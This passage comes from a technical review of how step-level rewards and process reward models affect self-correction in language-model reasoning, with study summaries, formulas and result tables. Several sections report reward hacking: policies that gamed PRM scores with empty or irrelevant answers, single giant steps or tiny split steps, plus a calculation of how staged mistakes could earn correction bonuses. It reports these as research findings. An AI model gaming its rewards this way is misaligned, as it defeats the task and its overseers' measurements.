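| gpt-oss-120b, first abandoned branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last abandoned branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the branch helped in every case. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt biases what the model does next, even after the model has abandoned it. Summarizing the branch never worked better than deleting it, which supports their conclusion. If the failed attempt had contained useful information, such as which approach to avoid, a summary should have worked better.

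However, using only traces that ended wrong can produce this result even if branches do no harm on average. Suppose a model has a 0.65 chance of success before a branch. Half of all branches lower the chance to 0.40 and half raise it to 0.90, so the average effect is zero. Traces with harmful branches fail six times as often as the others, and therefore make up six-sevenths of the failures. Among the failed traces, the average chance of success after the branch is:

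6/7 × 0.40 + 1/7 × 0.90 ≈ 0.47

Deleting the branch would return the chance to 0.65, an apparent gain of 18 percentage points, which is more than the real experiment found. The same selection weakens the evidence from the summaries, because useful dead ends are more likely to occur in the traces the team left out. Repeating the experiment on successful traces would show whether abandoned branches hurt in general or only in traces where they contributed to the failure.

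Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used successful and failed traces and replaced single sentences instead of branches. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote one right and one wrong trace for each of ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For every sentence, the team sampled 100 completions that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence in its place. They ignored replacements that meant much the same as the original. The importance of a sentence is the difference between the final answers in the two sets:

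importance = Σ p(a) × log(p(a) / q(a))

The sum is over the possible answers a, where p(a) is the share of completions that give answer a without the sentence and q(a) is the share with it. Sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked scored higher than sentences that calculated or recalled facts.

So backtracking influences the answer, but the measure doesn't show whether it helps or hurts. In the counting example, suppose every completion answers either 33 or 17. S4 raises the share of right answers from 0.45 to 0.90 and scores about 0.63. A sentence that lowered the share from 0.90 to 0.45 would score about 0.45, so backtracking that makes right answers less common can also look important.

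The two studies examined different parts of the trace, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that reflections rarely change anything. Kang and colleagues counted only text after the first candidate answer. Bogdan and colleagues ignored text after the point where more than 98% of completions gave the same answer. Both results hold if doubt matters before a model reaches an answer and seldom matters afterwards. That explanation needs more testing, given only ten problems and a single main model.

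### Wrong content in an intact structure

Mistakes that hurt the trace they appear in could still be useful in training. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 long traces from a reasoning model, after damaging the traces in different ways. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

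| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Right answers, undamaged | 66.3% |
| Wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Half of the digits randomized | 64.2% |
| 70% of the digits randomized | 62.0% |
| All digits randomized | 2.7% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| Steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All thinking steps deleted, solution kept | 49.5% |
| Steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

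The team concludes that the structure of the reasoning matters much more than the content of its steps. Training on wrong answers lowered the score by only about three points, while shuffling the steps removed the whole benefit of training. The model trained on shuffled steps learned to use phrases of self-correction, such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", but not when to use them. Over 92% of its responses began with such a phrase, before there was anything to reconsider.

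The randomized digits are weaker evidence than they seem. When 70% of the digits are replaced with random ones from 0 to 9, about 37% still match the original, because one replacement in ten matches by chance. Each of the nine wrong digits appears only about 7% of the time, so the right digit is still by far the most likely to come next. At 100% randomization, all ten digits are equally likely, so the model can't learn the right one from the data. That would explain why accuracy collapses between 70% and 100%. The model may have learned the right content despite the noise, so the result doesn't show that right content is unnecessary.

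A model that tends to count the multiples of 6 twice will do it repeatedly, so a mistake like S2 is not random noise. The traces with wrong answers are closer to this kind of mistake. Training on them worked almost as well as training on traces with right answers, but most of their steps may have been sound, and the experiment measured only final accuracy. It therefore shows that a model can learn long reasoning from flawed examples, but not whether the model learned anything from the flaws.

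The deletion result has a similar limit, because deleting all the thinking removed the sound steps along with the mistakes. Li, Cao and colleagues take the drop in performance as a sign that models need examples of errors and dead ends, but losing the sound steps could also have caused it.

These results are evidence against using strict step labels to choose training data. Traces with 70% of their digits randomized were far better training data than none, even though a correctness check would reject nearly every calculation in them. This is consistent with Zou and colleagues' earlier finding that PRMs can select worse traces than random selection does.

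### Whether imitation teaches recovery

Kang and colleagues tested recovery more directly. They found 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written one trace that corrected a wrong answer and another in which every candidate answer was right. Then they fine-tuned two ordinary models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on different mixtures of the two kinds of trace.

Training on more corrective traces hardly changed how often models followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one, a rate that should have risen if such traces teach recovery. The Llama model did this 5.0% of the time when trained on no corrective traces and 5.3% when trained only on them. For the Qwen model, the rates were 4.1% and 3.6%. Final accuracy hardly changed either.

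This is the best evidence against the claim that training on corrected mistakes teaches recovery, but it covers only corrected answers. A trace whose candidate answers are all right may still contain mistakes that the model fixed before reaching its first answer. Both kinds of training trace could therefore have taught models to fix mistakes made before the first answer.

More reflection of any kind did help. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues cut traces off at different candidate answers, from the first to the sixth, and kept the total amount of training text equal. Models trained on the longest versions were about 4 percentage points more accurate than models trained on the shortest. Nearly all of that gain, 3.75 points, came from better first answers. They suggest that a trace that solves the same problem several times shows the model several approaches. If so, the benefit comes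 from the extra right solutions, not the mistakes.

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, found that more exploration can make training data worse. They had DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b solve the same problems, about 500,000 in all, kept only the traces with right answers, and trained four other models on each model's traces. Training on the gpt-oss traces gave better results, by about 5 percentage points for the three Qwen models and 21 for the Llama model. Longer training and longer output limits did not close the gap.

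DeepSeek-R1 often moved to a new idea without pursuing the last one, whereas gpt-oss followed one line of deduction further. Models trained on their traces showed the same patterns, and those trained on DeepSeek-R1's often got stuck in redundant branches. The two teachers differ in other ways, so a comparison within the DeepSeek-R1 traces is more convincing. Removing the traces with the most frequent branching raised average accuracy on five benchmarks by 3.6 points, even though less training data remained.

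Deleting random steps from the DeepSeek-R1 traces also did little harm and sometimes helped, while deleting steps from the gpt-oss traces did serious harm. Li, Cao and colleagues had found that deleting steps was harmful, but their traces came from a different model. Deletion probably does less harm when more of the trace is redundant.

Kang and colleagues' finding that more reflection helps is consistent with this result if the effect depends on the kind of extra text. Their longer traces mostly derived a correct answer again, while Li, Xi and colleagues filtered out ideas that the model had barely tried. Neither experiment supports adding mistakes to training data for their own sake.

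### Search traces and reinforcement learning

Games let researchers control the mistakes exactly. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on hard Sudoku puzzles and on CountDown, where the player combines four numbers to reach a target. The backtracking model learned from the full record of a search program, including every dead end, while the direct model learned only from the path that led to the solution. At test time, the backtracking model wrote one long search, and the direct model used the same amount of computation to write many short attempts. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, and answers in these games are easy to check.

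The direct model did better than the backtracking model on CountDown but worse on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute this mainly to search depth, since Sudoku requires a much longer chain of decisions, which favours backtracking. They add that training on search traces can hurt, as it did on CountDown, because it ties the model to the search program's strategy and trains it to write out every step, including steps it could work out without writing them down. When the team left one intermediate step out of the CountDown traces, the backtracking model did about as well as the direct one.

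On CountDown, the backtracking model copied the program's methods, including its mistakes. It tended to make many mistakes on the same problems as the program did. Increasing the model's size from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't help, because it was already close to the program's success rate of 57%. The direct model, whose training data contained no dead ends, found more efficient strategies and improved with size. On Sudoku, where the program solved nearly all the puzzles, the backtracking model also improved with size.

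Reinforcement learning changed the comparison. After training this way on problems it had already seen, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the CountDown test problems, well above the 57% solved by the program it had imitated. It had learned both good and bad search habits by imitation, and rewards for right answers then improved its search. The direct model became much better at solving problems on the first attempt, but its attempts became less varied, so extra ones helped it less. The result gives some support to the Kimi team's hypothesis about learning from recovered mistakes, although these models were tiny and the games far simpler than mathematics.

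*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) makes a similar argument for language models. It reports that how much a model improves through reinforcement learning depends on how readily it already verifies its work, backtracks, sets subgoals and works backwards from the goal. A small amount of fine-tuning on these behaviours let models that lacked them improve substantially. This is causal evidence that the behaviours matter, because the fine-tuning changed them directly. But a model can verify a correct step or backtrack from a sound idea that leads nowhere, so neither behaviour requires a mistake.

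These findings could explain why Kang and colleagues saw no benefit from corrective traces, since they tested imitation without reinforcement learning afterwards. But they also compared two mathematics models before and after reinforcement learning, and found that first answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 percentage points while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.3 and 0.1. Their way of counting may explain the conflict with the CountDown result. If a model backtracks from several dead ends before giving any answer, they credit the improvement to its first answer.

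### Whether the text means what it says

Most of these studies assume that the text of a trace is a guide to how the model reached its answer. Feng and colleagues state this assumption openly, and Li, Yang and colleagues set out to test it. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) disputes it. The paper points to models that imitate the traces of a search algorithm, because a program can check those traces line by line. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) uses this approach with 50,000 mazes and traces that use fixed sentences to record each position the algorithm considers and its cost.

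*Stop Anthropomorphizing* argues that even models trained only on correct traces of this kind are not guaranteed to write valid ones. It suggests that a trace may improve accuracy by giving the model "a consistent pattern in the training data", whatever the trace's sentences mean. Reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers gives little reason to expect more valid traces. If this is right, marking S2 wrong describes the sentence but may not identify an error in the model's computation.

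The results on randomized digits and on steps written after the answer is settled partly support this view, but it can't be true of the whole trace. When Liao and colleagues changed one number at the start of the thinking, a model's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5%, which would not have happened if the content made no difference. The sceptical view is more plausible for text written after the model has settled on an answer than while it is still looking for one. A correctness label would mark a false statement as wrong in either place, but the statement's advantage would be close to zero once the answer is settled.

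## Whether penalizing wrong steps suppresses reflection

Even if corrected mistakes contribute nothing to a trace, penalizing them in training could do harm. A model can avoid the penalty by making fewer mistakes, but it can also do so by trying fewer uncertain ideas or by no longer pointing out that an earlier step was wrong. How a team turns step labels into a reward largely determines which of these the training encourages.

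### One trace under five rules

Under the rules from *Beyond the First Error*, the steps of the counting example have the labels 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The table scores this trace and two others under five rules for combining the labels. One of the others is a direct solution in three correct steps, and the other stops after S3 with the wrong answer, 17.

| Rule | Direct solution (1, 1, 1) | Mistake repaired (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) | Mistake left in place (1, 0, 0) |
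|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Sum, with −1 for a wrong step | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Last label | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The detour gets a higher plain sum than the direct solution, because S2 and S3 subtract nothing and every extra correct step adds to the total. Restating the question would also raise the sum. If each wrong step subtracts a point, the direct solution gets the higher sum. The mean gives the detour a lower score than the direct solution, the minimum gives it zero, and the last label gives both traces the same score.

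The last two columns show whether a model that has already made the mistake gains by correcting it. It gains nothing under the minimum, because a single zero makes the whole trace score zero. Under every other rule, the repaired trace scores higher than the one that stops at 17. So a rule can discourage mistakes and still encourage repairs, as the mean does.

Teams usually combine step scores with a reward for the right answer, which softens the effect of using the minimum step score. If a right answer adds 1 point, the three traces score 2, 1 and 0, so repairing the mistake once again raises the score. Using the minimum is therefore most likely to suppress reflection when the step scores are the only reward.

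The effect on reflection also depends on whether correcting a mistake cancels the penalty for making it. It does under progress rewards, but under right-or-wrong labels it does only if a team adds a rule for this.

Finally, a team can penalize wrong steps in every trace or only in traces that end in a wrong answer. The narrower penalty would not apply to the counting example, because its answer is right. That would largely address the Kimi team's worry about penalizing mistakes the model recovers from.

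### Staged mistakes

A refund larger than the penalty creates the opposite problem. Suppose a model always solves a certain problem and earns 1 point for the right answer. A team now adds a bonus b for each correction in a successful trace and charges nothing for mistakes. The model could then earn more by writing an error and correcting it. If it still reaches the right answer with probability q, the staged mistake pays whenever:

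q(1 + b) > 1, or b > (1 − q)/q

The easiest mistakes to stage are the ones the model reliably corrects, so q will be close to 1. If q is 0.98, staging a mistake raises the expected reward whenever the bonus is above about 0.02. With a bonus of 0.2, five staged mistakes raise the expected reward from 1 to about 1.8.

If the penalty for each mistake equals the reward for correcting it, a model gains nothing by staging mistakes to correct. Asking a judge to reward only genuine corrections would be less reliable, because S2 reads the same whether or not the model could have avoided it. The experiments described next gave no separate bonus for corrections, so their results don't test for staging. But the policies they trained did learn to exploit other features of the rewards, including the number of steps.

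### Rewarding a trace by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared the sum and the minimum in reinforcement learning. They trained a PRM on PRM800K, then used its scores to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 competition problems. Their method, PURE, gives each step t in a trace of n steps the following return, where r is a step's score:

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) up to and including the worst step, and 0 after it

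In the counting example, suppose S2 has the lowest score. S1 and S2 then both receive that score, and S3 to S6 receive zero. S4 finds the mistake, but it would also receive zero if it repeated the mistake, as long as it didn't score below S2. Training also subtracts an average over other responses to the problem, but this shifts both cases by the same amount.

The sum did far worse. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Cheng and colleagues explain the collapse with a nine-step response from training. The first three steps were thinking about how to proceed, and the last six were a solution with errors. The thinking steps scored well, so the sum made them more likely and made the wrong solution steps less likely. In this case, rewarding correct steps increased the thinking, but the model learned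 to think without solving the problem.

The table gives the average accuracy of the same model on five mathematics benchmarks. The last row combines PRM scores for all problems with answer checks for a tenth of them.

| Reward | All five benchmarks | Without AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| Right answers only | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| PRM scores, minimum | 49.3% | 45.4% |
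| PRM scores, minimum, and some right answers | 53.3% | 46.0% |

The minimum rule roughly matched outcome rewards and reached the same accuracy on MATH500 with about 30% as many training steps. Nearly all of the combined reward's large lead over both comes from AMC 2023, a small competition set. Each score comes from the best checkpoint saved during training, which somewhat inflates the results for every method.

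Cheng and colleagues document three ways in which policies gamed the PRM:

- Under the sum, the policy wrote thinking and no solution.
- When the team compared each step with the average step score of other responses, traces with more steps lost more. The policy learned to put everything into one enormous step.
- Under the minimum with no answer checks, the policy eventually wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step without knowing what comes next, so it gave these harmless remarks high scores.

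The third kind appeared at step 270 in the main experiment and affected every run that relied on the PRM alone. Checking answers for 10% of the problems prevented it in that experiment. But in another run, where the team doubled the weight of the PRM scores, training collapsed within five updates after the policy began writing long, repetitive responses that happened to end in right answers. Neither the answer checker nor the PRM penalized the repetition.

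The empty answers show that a penalty on the worst step can reward a model for avoiding mistakes by attempting nothing if no other part of the reward requires an answer. The experiments don't show whether milder avoidance appeared earlier, such as fewer checks or fewer risky attempts, because the team tracked accuracy, length and repetition but didn't count reflections. The models also weren't reasoning models that already wrote long, self-correcting traces.

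### Weighting the steps unevenly

A rule between the mean and the minimum of the step scores might still penalize bad steps without letting a single one determine the whole reward. *Step-GRPO*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, uses a weighted average that gives more weight to high-scoring steps and early steps. It then divides the average by ln(n + e), where n is the number of steps and e is about 2.72, which reduces the reward for long traces.

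With the temperature of 0.3 that the team used in training, the rule gives the three traces these scores.

| Trace | Weighted average | After dividing for length |
|---|---|---|
| Direct solution | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Mistake repaired | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| Mistake left in place | 0.93 | 0.53 |

The mistake barely changes the weighted average, since S2 and S3 together get about 2% of the weight. But the division for length reverses the order of the last two traces, so the PRM part of the reward is higher for stopping at the wrong answer than for correcting it. The full reward is still higher for the corrected trace, because Li and colleagues combined rewards for format, the right answer and the PRM score in the ratio 1:4:3. A penalty for extra steps can therefore discourage reflection even when the penalty for errors is negligible.

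The team trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on about 11,000 problems. The stronger one, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, improved from 28.7% to 36.7% on AIME 2024 and from 71.5% to 76.5% on AMC 2023. Its average response on AMC 2023 shrank from 7,906 tokens to 3,146. The reported lengths may not be fully reliable, because several exceed 10,000 tokens although the stated evaluation limit was about 8,000.

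The weaker model's responses grew steadily longer when it was trained with the minimum, mean or maximum as the aggregation rule, but became shorter in the second half of training under the weighted rule. Its accuracy rose fastest under the weighted rule and hardly at all under the maximum.

Traces grew longer under the minimum, although the simple calculation predicts that a rule giving nothing for a repaired mistake will favour short, safe ones. The reward for right answers may explain the growth, since it can favour continued work. The extra length could also be padding rather than corrections. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that the minimum overemphasizes detours and support this with an example from MATH500, but they measured accuracy, PRM scores and length, not how often the model backtracked.

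### Penalties only where the answer is wrong

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, used a PRM only to find the first error in traces with wrong answers. Their method, VPPO, gives the correct opening of such a trace a partial reward, so most of the penalty for the wrong answer falls on the rest of the trace. Traces with right answers keep their usual reward, whatever steps they contain.

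For example, suppose a model writes eight responses to a problem and gets half of them right. In each failed response, the first third earns the partial reward of 0.5. The average credit over the eight responses is then 0.58, and training subtracts it:

- All steps of a right response get 1 − 0.58 = +0.42.
- The opening of a failed response gets 0.5 − 0.58 = −0.08.
- The rest of a failed response gets 0 − 0.58 = −0.58.

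Without the partial reward, the correct responses would get +0.50 throughout and the failed ones −0.50. For one model, the team also set any negative credit for the opening to zero.

The counting example reaches the correct answer, 33, so all its steps get +0.42, including the mistake in S2. Suppose instead that S4 finds the mistake but S5 subtracts 15 rather than 16, making the final answer wrong. Every step from S2 onwards then gets −0.58, including S4's correct diagnosis. VPPO doesn't penalize successful repairs, but it keeps the first-error convention for unsuccessful ones. An outcome reward would also penalize S4 in this case, so this is more a missed chance to improve on outcome rewards than a new risk.

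The team compared VPPO with GRPO, which used only final answers, and with two other ways of using a PRM or judge. "Mean score added", taken from the *ReasonFlux-PRM* work, counts the average step score alongside the right answer, so a successful trace loses reward for its wrong steps. "Share of correct steps" does not change the reward for successful traces. It gives a failed trace more reward the later its first error comes, but spreads that reward over all its steps. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

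| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 16.8% | 37.1% |
| GRPO | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Mean score added | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Share of correct steps | 32.4% | 35.0% | 43.1% |
| VPPO | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

Adding the mean score did worse than GRPO on all three models, which fits the worry about penalizing successful traces. But the share of correct steps also did worse than GRPO on both base models, even though it does not affect successful traces, so where the credit goes within a failed trace evidently matters too. VPPO also solved more AIME problems than GRPO when each model had 128 attempts (59.9% against 53.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model, for example), so its better accuracy did not come with less variety.

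The policy learned to exploit this reward too. The team identified steps by labels such as "Step 1" and "Step 2", which the policy wrote itself. When every step before the first error was rewarded, the policy split its work into many tiny steps so that more text came before the error. The team greatly reduced this splitting by not rewarding the last stretch of text before the error, equal in length to the problem statement.

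To show that failed traces contain useful work, Liu, Yu and colleagues examined 3,000 of them and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, all 32 attempts had failed, but at least one continuation from the correct opening steps of a failed attempt succeeded. This second finding is weaker than it sounds because the team sampled 32 continuations from each opening. A problem could therefore get up to 1,024 extra attempts, and some of those would probably have succeeded even if they had started from scratch.

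### Replacing the mistake

A penalty makes a wrong step less likely but doesn't provide a correct one. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the model compare its failed trace with a reference solution, find the first error and write a single correct step, called an intervention, to replace it.

One study tested interventions on 334 problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all 128 attempts. The model continued 32 times from different points in its failed traces.

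| The continuation starts | Right answers | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| From the problem alone | 0.098% | 40 |
| After the mistake | 0.071% | 29 |
| Just before the mistake | 0.073% | 31 |
| After the intervention | 1.56% | 80 |
| After an intervention written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |

Removing the mistake made almost no difference, because the model nearly always failed again from the same point. Even a perfectly placed penalty would have achieved little on these problems until the model found a better step by chance. Interventions helped much less when written without the reference solution. The problems were exceptionally hard for this model, so the result may not hold for problems it sometimes solves.

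Yang, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned the model on correct openings followed by interventions, then applied ordinary outcome-based reinforcement learning. They left out the text after the intervention because including it nearly halved the number of problems the model could solve. The next table shows the average score across the four test benchmarks, two scored on single attempts and two on whether any of eight attempts succeeded.

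| Training | Average on the four test benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 25.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 32.0% |
| Fine-tuning on rewritten full solutions, then reinforcement learning | 28.7% |
| Fine-tuning on interventions, then reinforcement learning | 34.9% |

The lead over reinforcement learning alone is larger in the published averages, 33.7 against 28.3, because they also include performance on the training problems. The "self-reflections" in the paper are failed solutions that the model rewrote with access to the reference, so their weak result is not evidence against reflection within a trace.

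Interventions distinguish making fewer mistakes from correcting fewer of them, which penalties tend to conflate. In the counting example, the intervention would replace S2 with a step that immediately subtracts the 16 multiples of 6. A model that learned this would not need S4. It would correct itself less because it made fewer mistakes, without necessarily becoming worse at correcting those it still made. However, the fine-tuning gives it no practice at recovering from mistakes, since each example ends with the correct replacement. The later reinforcement learning can provide that practice, but the team measured success rates and not recoveries.

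These traces were at least long enough for recovery from errors to matter. Full responses averaged nearly 7,000 tokens, and more than 60% of first errors came after the fiftieth step.

### Penalties inside successful traces

The risk to reflection is most direct when a reward distinguishes between traces that all reach the right answer. Nie and colleagues used such a reward to remove redundant steps. Their method, ATTNPO, uses attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of a model's earlier text influences what it writes next. A few of the model's attention heads, the components that carry out this weighting, concentrate on the essential steps while the model writes its final solution. ATTNPO treats steps that get little attention from these heads as redundant, without judging whether they are right.

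The starting point is an outcome reward that favours shorter right answers. ATTNPO adjusts its effect on individual steps in two ways:

- If a right answer earns positive credit, the redundant steps receive less of it.
- If a right answer earns negative credit because it is long, the essential steps escape the penalty.

It does not act on traces with wrong answers. In the counting example, S2 and S3 would probably count as redundant if the written solution didn't use them. A check that only confirmed a right result probably would too. S4 might count as essential because it introduces the double counting that the solution must allow for.

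The team trained two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and compared ATTNPO with training on the same length-based reward but without the adjustments. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 8,005 | 70.2% | 6,561 |
| Length-based reward | 62.2% | 4,046 | 73.7% | 4,233 |
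| ATTNPO | 61.8% | 3,114 | 73.1% | 2,922 |

Nie and colleagues also counted phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" in the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to AIME 2024. The frequency of these phrases per thousand tokens dropped sharply during training, and the answers shrank by 54%, so the total number of phrases fell even further. If the frequency halved, for example, the total would fall by 77%.

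Reflection phrases became much rarer after training, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.1% to 37.7%. The trained model also matched or beat the original at nearly every number of attempts from 2 to 128. This is good evidence that much of the original self-checking was unnecessary. But the method penalizes redundancy, so the result doesn't show how penalizing mistakes would affect reflection. The count of reflection phrases also doesn't separate checks that find an error from checks that find nothing.

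ATTNPO puts less pressure on the model to shorten its answers on problems the model often fails, and applies that pressure later in training. When Nie and colleagues reduced or removed some of these allowances, answers became even shorter but accuracy fell, which suggests a limit to how far this pressure can safely go. They also used easy questions to identify the attention heads, because exploration on hard questions can look redundant and still contribute to the solution.

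Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, did penalize errors in successful traces. Their training has two stages. The first divides hard problems into smaller questions whose answers a program can check, and gives credit for answering them in order. In the second stage, a language model labels every step of a trace with a right answer as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversion or an error. The reward is zero for a wrong answer and otherwise:

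U × (1 − λ₁r₁)(1 − λ₂r₂)(1 − λ₃r₃)(1 − λ₄r₄) × 1/(1 + α ln(N + 1))

U is the share of useful steps, and r₁ to r₄ are the shares with the four unfavourable labels. The λs set the size of each penalty and are all below 1. The last factor reduces the reward as the number of steps N grows.

Suppose the judge marks S2 and S3 in the counting example as errors and the other steps as useful, and λ for errors is 0.5. Ignoring the length factor, the reward is 4/6 × (1 − 0.5 × 2/6) = 0.56. The direct solution would get 1, and the trace that stops at 17 would get 0. Repairing the mistake therefore always earns a higher reward than leaving it, which the minimum alone didn't guarantee. If the judge labelled S4 a reversion and applied the same penalty, the reward would fall to 0.38, still above zero.

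GRPO then compares each trace with others for the same problem, so the effect on reflection depends on how hard the problem is. If the other seven responses are direct solutions, the average reward is 0.94 and the repaired trace gets 0.56 − 0.94 = −0.38. Training then discourages the whole trace, including S4. If the other seven fail, the average is 0.07 and the same trace gets +0.49. A reward of this kind would suppress corrections on easy problems and strengthen them on hard ones, which may be roughly what one wants. However, a model trained mostly on problems it finds easy may also learn to avoid corrections on hard ones.

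The main results are for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and two sources of training problems, with accuracy averaged over four mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Training problems | Training | Accuracy | Tokens | Position of first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Math | GRPO | 55.8% | 6,936 | 0.61 |
| DAPO-Math | First stage only | 65.9% | 6,948 | 0.64 |
| DAPO-Math | Both stages | 66.4% | 5,815 | 0.70 |
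| Big-Math | GRPO | 53.6% | 8,228 | 0.66 |
| Big-Math | First stage only | 62.4% | 6,245 | 0.67 |
| Big-Math | Both stages | 64.8% | 5,994 | 0.74 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came before the penalties were added. Adding them raised average accuracy by a further 0.5 and 2.4 percentage points, so they did no obvious damage, and shortened the traces by 16% and 4%, respectively. The first error also came later, as a fraction of the trace, which suggests that the model made fewer mistakes early on. But the length factor and the extra credit for useful steps were also in effect, so the results don't isolate the effect of penalizing errors and reversions.

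### Fewer mistakes or weaker repair

Of these studies, only the one by Nie and colleagues reports a count of reflection phrases, and they penalized redundancy. The others report accuracy, length or indirect measures of the reasoning.

| Method | Traces it adjusts step by step | Main measures besides accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PURE | all | length, repetition |
| Step-GRPO | all | length, PRM score |
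| VPPO | failed | success over many attempts, number of steps |
| InT | failed, by replacing a step | success over many attempts |
| ATTNPO | successful | length, success over many attempts, reflection phrases |
| SCOPE-RL | successful | length, share of useful steps, position of first error |

Counting actual corrections would still not be enough, because the count depends both on how often the model makes mistakes and on how often it repairs them. In the invented figures below, a trace contains at most one mistake, and every unrepaired mistake leads to a wrong answer.

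| Model | Traces with a mistake | Mistakes repaired | Traces with a repair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Makes fewer mistakes | 20% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Repairs less often | 40% | 25% | 10% | 70% |
| Both | 12% | 25% | 3% | 91% |

The second and third models correct themselves equally often, but only the third has become less able to recover from mistakes. The last model is the most worrying because it has the highest accuracy on these problems, and a benchmark similar to the training problems would not reveal its weakness. On harder problems, where it and the original model both made a mistake in 60% of their traces, it would get 55% right and the original would get 70%.

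To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to test each model on the same mistake. They could cut a trace just after a known error, such as S2, and have each model continue from there. They should compare the original model, one trained with step penalties, and one trained equally long on outcomes alone, since outcome training also changes how a model checks its work. Each model should also continue from a version with the error corrected. If success after the error rises from 0.40 to 0.45 while success after the corrected step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the model has become better at the problems but slightly worse at recovering, because the ratio of the first success rate to the second has fallen from 0.50 to 0.47.

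Some of the errors should come from each model's own traces, because a model may find another model's mistakes easier to notice. Some of the problems should be harder than those in training. Researchers would also need to have the models continue from correct openings, to see how often they raise unnecessary doubts. If the penalized model raises fewer doubts there than the outcome-trained model but recovers from real mistakes as often, it has lost only unnecessary checking. If it recovers less often, the penalties have weakened self-correction.

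Yang, Bai and colleagues ran part of this test when they had their untrained model continue from its own mistakes. It succeeded less than one time in a thousand, which leaves almost no room to detect a decline. Repeating the test before and after training, on problems where recovery is difficult but fairly common, would be much more informative. To detect a fall in recovery from 50% to 40% with reasonable confidence, a team would need about 390 separate mistakes for each model, which is far fewer than the number of traces generated in any of these training runs.
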